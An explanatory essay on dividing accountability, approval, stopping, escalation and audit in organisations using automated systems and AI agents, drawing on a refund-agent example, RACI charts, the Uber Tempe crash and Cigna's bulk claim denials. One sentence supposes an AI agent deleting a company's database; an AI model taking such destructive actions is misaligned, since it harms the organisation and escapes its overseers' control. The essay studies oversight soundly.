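# Accountability and the authority to decide, intervene, escalate and audit in organisations that use automated systems

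## What are the five roles, and how do they differ?

Organisations use software to grant loans, screen job applicants, schedule staff and refund customers. An automated system is software that makes or carries out such decisions with little or no human action in each case. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools such as accounts, files and payment systems. Automating an action does not settle who answers for the outcome, who may approve the action, who may stop it, who may take a concern to a higher authority, and who may examine the record afterwards.

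The five roles are accountability, decision authority, intervention authority, escalation authority and audit authority. This division draws on public administration, management, safety practice and auditing. It is an analytical tool rather than an established standard, and no published scheme appears to use exactly these five roles; the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, for instance, assigns four functions. The division helps identify what an organisation lacks, since a firm can fill four of the roles well and still suffer harm through a failure in the fifth. It may also have an accountability gap, in which harm occurs and either no one who could have prevented it has to answer for it, or the person who has to answer could not have prevented it.

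### Definitions

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify an outcome to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. The owner is the named person who carries that duty. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys the word's use across several disciplines and cites a review that counted 113 conceptions in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone. The paper finds a common relation between someone who gives an account and someone who receives it. The giver first supplies information, then the receiver asks questions and the giver defends the conduct, and finally the receiver reaches a judgment, which may bring a sanction or a remedy. Without that last phase, only a soft form of accountability remains, a distinction the paper takes from the political scientist Jonathan Fox. *Responsible AI by Design*, a set of university lecture notes,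 offers a quick way to check that an owner exists, which is to see whether the organisation can put one name next to each consequential decision.

Decision authority is the power to approve or refuse an action, or the rules for a class of actions. It includes the power to restart after a stop. With automated systems the rules matter most, because a person approves a limit once and thousands of actions follow. The person approving must be able to refuse, and a sign-off by someone who lacks the information, time or power to do so is only nominal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same standard to governing bodies: "a council that can recommend but not decide is a committee". Economists make a related distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions.

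Intervention authority is the power to pause, limit or stop an action or system already under way without the approver's prior consent. Someone who has to call the approver first can only propose a stop. Perez's legal study *The Law of Stop* (2026) treats who may stop what as a separate question from what a person can technically interrupt. The authority to stop is widest on an escalator, where anyone present may press the red emergency stop button.

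The authority to stop a system does not include the authority to restart it. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey of AI agents, would instead let one reviewer pause, reject or resume a workflow, and would give that reviewer the relevant evidence, the proposed action and any unresolved uncertainty. That arrangement suits a reviewer who handles one case at a time. But restarting a system that acts thousands of times a day means approving it again. Somebody has to judge whether the cause of the problem is gone, and the person who stopped the system in the middle of the night may be unable to tell.

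Escalation authority is the right to move a question to a higher or independent level. It differs from making a suggestion because that level must answer. Audit authority is the right to obtain evidence about what happened, judge it independently and report the finding. Auditors leave any changes, such as reversing a payment or rewriting a rule, to the people who read the report.

### Doing the work, legal liability and technical permission

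All five roles are separate from doing the work. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) makes this separation by defining a Responsibility Anchor, a person or organisational role with formal authority to accept or reject the risk that remains after all safeguards (residual risk). An AI agent may carry out the work within a boundary and be recorded in the logs as the executor, but in this model an identifiable human or institution still accepts the risk. The paper leaves open whether future law might give AI systems legal personality.

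Legal liability also differs from accountability inside an organisation. In the account that Cranefield and Oren adopt from the public-administration scholar Melvin Dubnick, liability follows from rules that carry sanctions for non-compliance, whatever position a person holds. A firm can owe a customer compensation for a mistake that nobody inside it ever has to explain, and a manager may have to explain a loss even if no law was broken.

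Technical permission is the easiest of the three to confuse with authority, because computer systems use the same vocabulary. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether policy and delegation allow it, and access control, which enforces that decision. An agent may hold a valid token, the piece of data a system accepts as proof of permission, and still lack delegated authority for a specific request. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, attribute the problem to missing information in credentials. A credential may state that a system can perform a class of actions but omit the purposes and conditions its grantor had in mind.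 If no other control enforces those conditions, the software is limited only by what it is able to do. Conversely, a person may have the right to pause a system but no working login to the screen that pauses it.

### One faulty refund rule

An imaginary retailer uses an AI agent to issue refunds. The head of customer service is the owner. A finance controller approves the limits on the agent's refunds. A duty officer watches operations around the clock and may pause the agent. Clerks, who read customers' messages, may escalate a concern to the chief risk officer, who works outside customer service. Internal audit may obtain records from any department and reports to the board.

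On a Monday the finance controller approves a new rule that lets the agent refund any order up to €100, without a clerk, if the carrier's tracking data show no delivery ten days after dispatch. The controller could have refused the rule or set a lower limit. On Wednesday one carrier changes its code for delivered parcels in both old and new records. The agent treats the unfamiliar code as a missing delivery and starts refunding orders that customers have already received.

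By Friday a clerk has read a dozen messages from puzzled customers who have received refunds but still have the goods. The clerk's team leader replies that finance approved the rule. The clerk then sends the question to the chief risk officer, who must answer within two working days. Meanwhile the agent keeps paying refunds. On Saturday night the duty officer sees refunds running at five times the usual rate and pauses the agent, without reaching the controller or knowing the cause. Genuine claims must now wait for clerks to handle them by hand.

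On Monday the chief risk officer answers that the carrier's data alone cannot justify a refund. The controller refuses to restart the agent until the rule requires a second sign of non-delivery, and approves the amended version two days later. Internal audit takes payment records directly from the payment system, compares them with the carrier's records and finds 600 wrong refunds, worth €30,000. It also reports that nobody tested the rule on that carrier's data before approval. The head of customer service has to explain to the board why the department proposed an untested rule and what it will change. The loss comes out of the department's budget, and the board considers it in the head's annual review.

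| Role and holder | When it acts | What it can change | What it needs most | How its absence shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability: head of customer service | The firm names the owner before the action; the owner gives an account after it | The remedy and the owner's own standing; nothing in the past action | Information about the outcome, and enough influence to have prevented it | The board asks about the €30,000 and each department points to another |
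| Decision authority: finance controller | Before the action, and again before a restart | Whether a rule runs, and within what limits | Information, time and the power to refuse | The rule goes live although nobody has weighed it |
| Intervention authority: duty officer | During the action | Whether the system keeps running, and how widely | Speed, and a control that works | Staff watch wrong refunds go out while they look for someone to ask |
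| Escalation authority: clerks, to the chief risk officer | Before, during or after | Who has to answer the question | A receiver independent of the person in charge, with a deadline | Clerks know about the fault for weeks before senior managers do |
| Audit authority: internal audit | Mostly after the action | What the board knows | Independence, and direct access to records | The only account of the refunds comes from the people who ran them |

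The needs in the fourth column conflict. A controller should take time to check the carrier's data before approving a rule, but a duty officer who took that time on Saturday night would let more refunds go out. Internal audit needs to be independent of customer service, while the owner has to be involved enough to change how the department works. One person could hold several of the roles, but would then have to meet conflicting needs over the same refunds.

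### RACI and the letters it lacks

Many organisations already write down who does what in a chart called RACI, after the words responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Activities run down the side, roles run across the top, and each cell holds a letter. In *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, a much-copied guide by Smith and Erwin, R marks "the doer", who completes the task. A marks the person who is ultimately answerable for it and has yes-or-no authority and a veto. C marks experts who give their views before the decision, and I marks people who are told about it afterwards. Several people may share an R, but each activity has exactly one A. A similar guide from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) adds that a consulted person has no veto.

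The letter A therefore combines the roles of owner and approver. The retailer has given those roles to two people, but only one of them can hold the A for the refund rule. If the head of customer service takes it, the finance controller drops to a C and loses the power to refuse. If the controller takes it, the head of customer service no longer answers for the refunds that the department's agent pays. Smith and Erwin justify the merger with the rule "Authority must accompany accountability", which protects people from answering for things they could not affect. However, the merger also means that nobody other than the owner can refuse.

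RACI has no letter for stopping, escalating or auditing. For the refund rule, the duty officer, the clerks and the internal auditors would probably each get an I, for "informed". Smith and Erwin say that informed people may have to act on a decision, but an I gives them no power over it. The missing roles are left out mainly because the chart exists to get a product or service delivered, and they mostly hold delivery back. Some variants add a letter for quality review or for a verifier, which comes close to audit.

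An organisation can also keep the four letters and add rows. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, does this for AI agents in large companies, with a 14-row chart that includes triggering an emergency stop and handling a compliance incident. Including a row for stopping is better than leaving it out, but the letters fit the added rows badly. In Goujon's key, R performs and A approves. On the emergency-stop row, a role called the Intent Architect holds both R and A, the chief information security officer holds only R, and the business owner holds C. Read literally, the security officer needs someone else's approval, and a consultation with the business, before performing the stop. Intervention authority is meant to let someone act without either. The chart has no row for escalating a concern. Internal audit is informed of twelve activities and consulted on two, while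 a separate Policy Auditor both co-signs new policies and audits the agents that run under them.

The same difficulty arises in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which rebuilds a RACI chart around institutional layers. In that chart, the external layer is not accountable for or consulted on anything, even though every record is ultimately meant for it.

Even the letters RACI does have cause confusion. *What Companies Get Wrong About Decision Rights* (Greer, Jordan and Sytch, 2026) calls RACI the most common tool of its kind and reports a poll of 30 partners at a consultancy that had used it for years. Half thought the accountable person had the final say, and half thought the responsible person did. Greer and colleagues use R for the two to four people who debate a decision with the accountable person, whereas Smith and Erwin use it for the person who does the work. Greer and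 colleagues attribute the problems to misuse and recommend that teams write the chart together. McKinsey's *The limits of RACI* blames the tool itself, because too many people end up with a vote or a veto.

McKinsey's replacement, DARE, has deciders, advisers, recommenders and execution stakeholders. Bain & Company promotes RAPID, whose roles are input, recommend, agree, decide and perform. Both clarify who approves, but neither includes a role for stopping or auditing. McKinsey discusses escalation, partly as a waste of time when junior staff push delegated decisions back up. Advisers in DARE may not delay a decision by demanding more data or debate. This suits a management team that struggles to decide. When a retailer's agent is already paying out money, the problem is how to stop it, and a faster decision process would not have given the duty officer a pause button.

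### Oversight in three layers

Research on human oversight of AI starts from the running system, so stopping that system is central to it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework that grew from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. In the framework, a task layer contains the system, its users and their organisation. An oversight layer surrounds the task layer, and the people in it monitor the task, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then watch the effect and begin again.

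The framework further divides oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person halts, changes or overrides individual outputs before they do harm. For example, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people look at patterns across many cases, which may lead developers to retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight means enforcing regulations and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to demand retraining. At the retailer, the duty officer would do real-time oversight, and the engineers who study refund patterns would do systemic oversight.

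These layers group people by what they watch and over what period, while the five roles group them by what they are entitled to do, so a single layer can contain several roles or lack one. In the same paper's hiring example, an AI system scores recorded job interviews, and poor audio can lower the scores of applicants whose first language is not English. The hiring manager, in the real-time layer, can ignore a score and assess the applicant independently, but only the technician in the systemic layer and the compliance officer can stop the scoring module. The manager may be the first to notice a fault but can correct only the case at hand and report the rest.

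Gaube and colleagues define intervention broadly, to cover correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning a system. This suits a general model of oversight, since any of these responses might reduce a risk. But using one word for both halting and escalating hides whether the system is still running. The retailer's clerk escalated on Friday, and the duty officer halted the agent on Saturday night. Under the broad definition both intervened, although the wrong refunds continued for more than a day after the clerk's message. A policy that says staff "can intervene" may mean that they can stop the agent, or only that they can write to someone who can.

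The powers to halt and to escalate also fail for different reasons. A halt fails when the person lacks permission, a working control or the courage to use it, while an escalation fails when the receiver does not reply. In the hiring example, each layer is told to report problems to the others, but there is no deadline for an answer. A firm that records both kinds of failure as failed interventions will not know whether it needs a pause button or a deadline for the chief risk officer's reply.

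The framework gives useful tests of whether overseers can halt a system. They need authority, skill, willingness and a correct picture of the situation, and a way to halt the system must be available and workable at that moment. In its air traffic control example, controllers and supervisors may override a recommendation, disable a malfunctioning system and escalate a problem to technical staff, and the paper lists each as a separate authority.

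## Can people be accountable for outcomes they do not control?

The imaginary retailer's head of customer service had to explain the wrong refunds to the board, although other people had approved the rule and triggered the errors. Some writers consider it unjust and pointless to make a person in that position answer for the outcome. Others think it gives the person a reason to gain the control they lacked. Much depends on what the person has to account for.

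### Conduct and outcomes

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, calls the giver of an account the actor and the receiver the forum. The actor may be a person or an organisation, and the forum may be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor is obliged to give an explanation, take questions from the forum and face a judgement that may have consequences, which are the same steps that Cranefield and Oren describe.

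This definition excludes much of what organisations call accountability. A firm that publishes its error rates is transparent, but publication alone does not subject it to scrutiny by any particular forum. A manager who comments on a failure only when it suits them is not obliged to explain it. The definition requires only that consequences be possible. They range from a fine to the embarrassment of explaining oneself on television, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

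In Bovens's definition, the actor accounts for their conduct. A bad outcome usually prompts the questions, but the actor answers for what they did, allowed or failed to check. The head of customer service could not control the carrier's codes but could have had the rule tested before proposing it, and the board asked about that test. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control in the wider sense, which includes orders, laws and financial incentives that direct people in advance. A person can therefore be accountable in his sense without having controlled the outcome. Whether the forum's judgement is fair is a separate question that depends on how much the person could have done.

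### The problem of many hands

Many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that officials should still be judged personally, by asking whether their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

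Bovens looks at the same problem from an outside forum's position. Decisions pass through many people, committee members follow practices they inherited, and people often leave before their ideas turn out badly, so an organisation's conduct results from what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

Bovens describes four strategies that a forum can use:

- Under corporate accountability, it holds the organisation itself to account and avoids the search for individuals.
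- Under hierarchical accountability, it calls the highest official, who takes the blame outside and questions subordinates inside.
- Under collective accountability, it may pick any member to answer for the whole. Bovens thinks this suits only special cases such as cabinets, because a statistician who processed some figures is not as guilty as the director who ordered secret accounts.
- Under individual accountability, it judges people by their own contributions. Bovens considers this morally far more adequate when it comes to sanctions, but it requires the forum to find out who did what.

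Automated systems increase the number of contributors to an outcome. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, an opinion article about AI agents, observe that an agent's actions emerge from training data, objectives, design choices and live inputs that nobody fully controls. They also warn against ending an inquiry by saying that the system behaved autonomously. If an agent deletes a company's database, investigators can look for the people who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

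The question is harder when nobody made an obvious mistake. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, imagines an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive who approves the recommendation. Each step may leave out a few assumptions and doubts, until the executive commits the organisation on grounds that no longer support the decision. Hill proposes this as a theory and has not tested it. If it is right, a reviewer who judges each contribution separately will find little to criticise, and only someone accountable for the whole chain has a reason to check what was lost.

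### The moral crumple zone

A forum that cannot trace everyone who contributed to an accident may blame the person closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person's position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with only limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's main cases were the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts stressed human error, although the design of the automation had shaped what the operators could understand and do.

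Blaming people for outcomes they do not control can be called unfair because blame commonly requires that the person had a reasonable chance to act differently. Someone who could not see a fault, understand it or stop the system had no such chance. Automation can also reduce that chance gradually, by leaving an operator with little to do for hours and then requiring full attention and skill within seconds.

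One objection to holding people accountable for outcomes they do not control is that it is useless for preventing future harm. A sanction is supposed to change how people behave, but an operator who lacked the means to prevent the harm cannot do better next time, and neither can a replacement working with the same system. Once the forum has blamed the operator, it may also stop asking about design, staffing and training, which gives the people who made those decisions less reason to change them.

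Both charges are weaker the more control the operator actually has. An operator with some control may deserve some of the blame, even if others deserve more.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

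The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds before the crash. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking when this could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator, Vasquez, to intervene. She had looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

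The board determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's site, questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That doubt is strongest for the last 1.2 seconds, but a driver who had been watching the road would have had longer to react, so Vasquez had some control.

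But Uber had made her job harder. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention in people who monitor a system that usually works. Uber had deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. It had the means to review how operators behaved on past trips but rarely did so. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), it had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The board listed inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to Uber's safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

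Prosecutors declined to charge Uber as a corporation, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so it was only a matter of time before something happened. Her lawyers also disputed what had distracted her, saying that she was reading a messaging program on a work phone while a television show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat.

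Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor barred it from further testing in the state. But the criminal court judged only Vasquez, the operator. The NTSB examined the company's conduct at length, but it was, in Bovens's terms, a forum that could not punish anyone. It does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil cases for damages.

The prosecution over the Tempe crash ended with one person held responsible, the operator Vasquez, although MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* treats the crash as a case in which nobody could name a single culprit. Uber made later tests safer by restoring the second operator, monitoring operators' attention in real time and making the Volvo's emergency braking available again. Vasquez could have watched the road, but she had no power to make any of those changes.

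### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Most people who answer for automated decisions do so outside court. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who had used a workplace AI system regularly for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five worked in finance, and five either held management roles or worked under automated scheduling or similar systems. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes, took place at the participant's workplace and included a demonstration of the system.

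The researchers then compared who made the consequential decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who suffered if it went wrong. In healthcare, doctors received suggestions and made the final decision. In finance, an automated underwriting system approved or refused loans, and bank staff told the customers. One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and could not explain why. Branch managers knew of bankruptcies that had followed medical bills or natural disasters, but the system gave them little opportunity to record such circumstances or change the result.

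Lee and colleagues call this pattern accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers remain answerable for an outcome after authority over it has moved partly or fully to the AI system. The loan staff are a mild example. They had to answer customers' questions, but the interviews do not show that the bank punished them for the system's decisions. Bovens describes an actor who explains their own conduct, but the loan staff also had to justify conduct that was not theirs. The people who chose the system and set its lending criteria could have given a better account, but they did not deal with the customer directly.

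In the management cases, people had to justify disagreeing with the system more than agreeing with it. A recruiting director said that, once the system had made a recommendation, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". An employee who wants to avoid awkward questions therefore has a reason to follow the system even when it seems wrong.

The sample is small, and each type of arrangement came almost entirely from one sector, so the study cannot separate the effect of the arrangement from the effect of working in, say, a bank. It also includes no customers and nobody who bought or designed the systems. A separate field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology points to a similar conclusion. Anne-Sophie Mayer and two colleagues described it in Harvard Business Review, in an article summarised by SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). They found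 that when employees could not keep learning from the people to whom they explained decisions, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer.

### The case for holding a senior person answerable

The usual management advice is still to make a named person responsible for every decision. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked their panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles, 72% of the 29 who responded agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral. Most of the quoted panellists feared that describing agents as decision makers would let firms avoid responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement and said that such governance need not fail. The poll records the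 opinions of a chosen group and is not evidence about which arrangements work.

The article on the panel recommends naming an accountable human for every decision. It also recommends governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it, so that responsibility stays shared. SmarterArticles describes a tension between these recommendations, because naming someone is much easier than setting up a shared arrangement, and the person named may be an employee who had little power to stop the system. The tension is smaller if that person is senior enough to change the arrangement.

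The main argument for holding senior managers answerable even for events they did not control is that control is partly a matter of choice. A manager who expects to answer for a system has a reason to demand tests, staff, regular reports and a way to stop it, and to refuse to run it without them. If ignorance is an excuse, the manager has a reason to remain ignorant. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards described how senior bankers had avoided responsibility for serious failures by claiming that they did not know or that a group had decided.

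The Senior Managers Regime followed, applying to UK banks from 2016 and later to most of the financial sector. Firms must record what each senior manager is responsible for. When a firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can take action against the manager responsible for that area if the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position to prevent or end the breach. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament replaced it before it took effect, so the regulator must now prove that they did not.

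The "reasonable steps" test assesses what a person did to prevent a bad outcome. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform built by a sister company, Sabis, and the move caused months of disruption. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Abarca did not run Sabis, but the PRA found that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly, and that he had not obtained enough assurance that Sabis was ready. He could have demanded that assurance before the move, whereas Vasquez could not have expected to get a second operator by demanding one.

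UK regulators have applied the same regime to AI. In September 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, said it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including those for senior managers. In *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (January 2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance senior managers should have about AI systems that might harm consumers.

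Such guidance matters because it is hard to judge what is "reasonable" when nobody can fully explain a model's reasoning. A manager can still limit the decisions a model makes, test it on past cases, monitor its error rates and keep a manual alternative ready. But if it is unclear how much testing is required, a cautious manager may collect documents that look good in an investigation but do little to prevent harm. Evidence on the regime's effects is limited. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, about 95% of surveyed firms said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but the PRA supervises those firms, which may have influenced their answers.

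### What experiments found

Psychologists have tested parts of what both sides predict about behaviour. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was usually right. They could err by missing a problem because the aid did not report it, or by following the aid's advice when more reliable instruments contradicted it. The researchers told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors of both kinds than students who had nothing to justify. Students who had to answer for other parts of the task, such as how quickly they responded, did not show the same improvement.

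The result supports accountability for people who have the means to check. These students had the correct instruments in front of them and only needed a reason to look. The result provides little evidence about a loan officer who cannot see why the system refused a customer. But in an earlier simulator study of 25 professional pilots, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, but the researchers had not assigned that feeling at random, so these pilots may simply have been more careful.

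*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the psychological research, found that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under particular conditions. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it, and they must not know which answer the audience prefers. They must also expect the audience to be well informed and to care about accuracy and about how they reached their judgement. People who know the audience's view tend to move towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

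Lerner and Tetlock also compared accountability for the process of a decision with accountability for its outcome. In one experiment they reviewed (Simonson and Staw, 1992), people had already put money into a course of action that was going badly. Those who expected to be evaluated on how they made their decisions committed less additional money to it than those who expected to be evaluated on the result. In other experiments, process accountability made people's confidence match their accuracy more closely. These findings favour a test like "reasonable steps" over punishment for bad results alone.

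A larger and longer experiment complicates that conclusion. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different forms of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy (outcome accountability) made more accurate forecasts than those who answered for following good methods (process accountability), and the gap grew over time. But process accountability led people to share more useful knowledge. Combining the two produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone and more sharing than outcome accountability alone.

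The forecasters received repeated feedback and could adjust their predictions, but a safety driver may see one fatal emergency in a career, and a banker may never learn whether a refused customer would have repaid the loan. Outcome accountability is more useful for managers who see thousands of results and can change the system that produces them. For staff who work with individual recommendations, the experiments suggest asking how they checked each one. That would have to include the recommendations they accepted, because staff who must justify only their disagreements have a reason to stop disagreeing.

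## When does the power to approve amount to a real decision?

Staff may approve whatever an automated system proposes because they want to avoid awkward questions, or because they lack the time or information to do anything else. Either way, the organisation's records name a person as the approver, although the system in effect made the decision. Economists described this problem in company hierarchies decades before AI agents existed, and their work helps identify what an approver needs.

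### Four steps in a decision

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps. Initiation means producing a proposal, ratification means choosing which proposals go ahead, and implementation means carrying out the chosen ones. Monitoring means measuring how well the people involved performed and rewarding them accordingly. Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control".

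They argue that large organisations keep management and control apart because the people who manage decisions usually spend other people's money. Shareholders take most of the gain or loss, so a manager who could approve their own proposals might favour projects that bring them status or an easier job. If the same manager also measured the results, other people might not notice. Separation here means that no one person has exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision. A person may still propose one project and approve someone else's.

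The exception is a small firm in which a few people hold most of the relevant knowledge, because a separate approver would have to learn at some expense what they already know. Such firms usually restrict ownership to the same few people, who then bear the losses from their own bad decisions. As evidence, Fama and Jensen point out that large companies, big professional partnerships, mutual insurers and non-profits all use hierarchies and boards to separate proposing decisions from approving them. This shows how common the separation is, but not how carefully the approvers check.

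Large organisations delegate proposals because people lower down know things that are hard to pass on, and this also makes it difficult for an approver to check a proposal carefully. An automated system can both produce a proposal and carry it out, so the approver may be the only person involved before the action takes effect.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a mathematical model of how the right to decide (formal authority) can come apart from effective control (real authority). In the model, a superior and a subordinate choose one project or none. At first all the projects look alike, and some would turn out very badly. The superior investigates and learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Each can raise that probability by working harder. Three outcomes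 are possible:

- With probability E, the superior knows the projects' value and picks the best one from the superior's point of view, whatever the subordinate proposes.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only the subordinate knows. The superior follows the proposal, because a blind choice could be much worse. The subordinate then has real authority.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither knows, and they choose no project.

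Suppose an automated system makes 2,000 proposals a day and a reviewer has time to examine 100 of them properly, so E is 0.05. If the system always has good grounds for its proposals, e is 1, and the system has real authority over 95% of them, or 1,900 a day, even though the reviewer's name is on all 2,000.

The model assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends no project, but many automated systems produce an answer whether or not there are good grounds for it. If there were good grounds for only 90% of the system's proposals, about 190 of the 1,900 unexamined ones would go ahead with no sound basis.

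Following a proposal without checking it can still be sensible. Suppose the superior would earn a profit of B from their own preferred project and an average of αB from the subordinate's. The number α, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how closely their interests agree. If the superior identifies their preferred project with probability E, and the subordinate identifies theirs with probability e, the superior's expected profit before the cost of investigating is EB + (1 − E)eαB. When α is close to 1, a superior who follows the subordinate's proposal loses little.

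This result assumes that the subordinate's favourite project is at least as good for the superior as doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that if some proposals would cause a loss, a superior who knows nothing about them can still withhold approval until the subordinate supplies verifiable evidence that rules the loss out. The imaginary retailer's finance controller could not have checked every carrier's data personally, but could have refused to approve the refund rule until someone produced test results.

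The model also explains why urgent proposals receive less scrutiny. In one version, the superior starts investigating when the proposal arrives, and every hour of delay costs an hour of profit. If we ignore interest, an investigation is worth starting only when h(1 − α)T is greater than α, where T is the number of hours the project would be useful and h is the initial hourly rate at which an investigation succeeds. With α at 0.9 and h at 0.5, T has to exceed 18 hours. If only profit matters, a reviewer should therefore immediately approve a proposal that will be worthless by evening. The case for waiting is much stronger if a wrong approval could injure someone.

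Aghion and Tirole find that a firm benefits from overloading its managers to some extent, because subordinates work harder to find good projects when they expect less interference. Overruling software does not reduce its effort, so a firm that overloads the reviewers of an automated system loses control and gets little of this benefit.

### What an approver needs

An approver makes a real decision only if they have relevant information, enough time to examine it, the competence to judge it and the practical ability to refuse. Information, time and competence together determine E in the model. An approver may be unable to refuse in practice even when the rules allow it, for example because a manager routinely reverses refusals or because each refusal puts them behind on a target. An approver who lacks any of the four gives only nominal approval, but may still be blamed later, becoming a "moral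 crumple zone".

Giving an executive more information does not necessarily help. In Hill's theory, assumptions and doubts get lost on the way to the executive. A long report can make them harder to find than a one-page summary that includes them. Even when an AI system explains its output well, its caveats can still be lost if someone later leaves them out of the briefing.

### Cigna's bulk denials

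Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported that the health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Software flagged claims that did not match Cigna's list of accepted tests and procedures for particular illnesses, and doctors employed as medical directors signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

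At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken that doctor more than 10,000 hours.

On this account, the doctors were competent to decide but had neither the time nor the information to do so. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." It is less clear whether they could refuse. ProPublica does not report that Cigna punished anyone for questioning a denial, but each doctor received a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, and opening files would have slowed them down.

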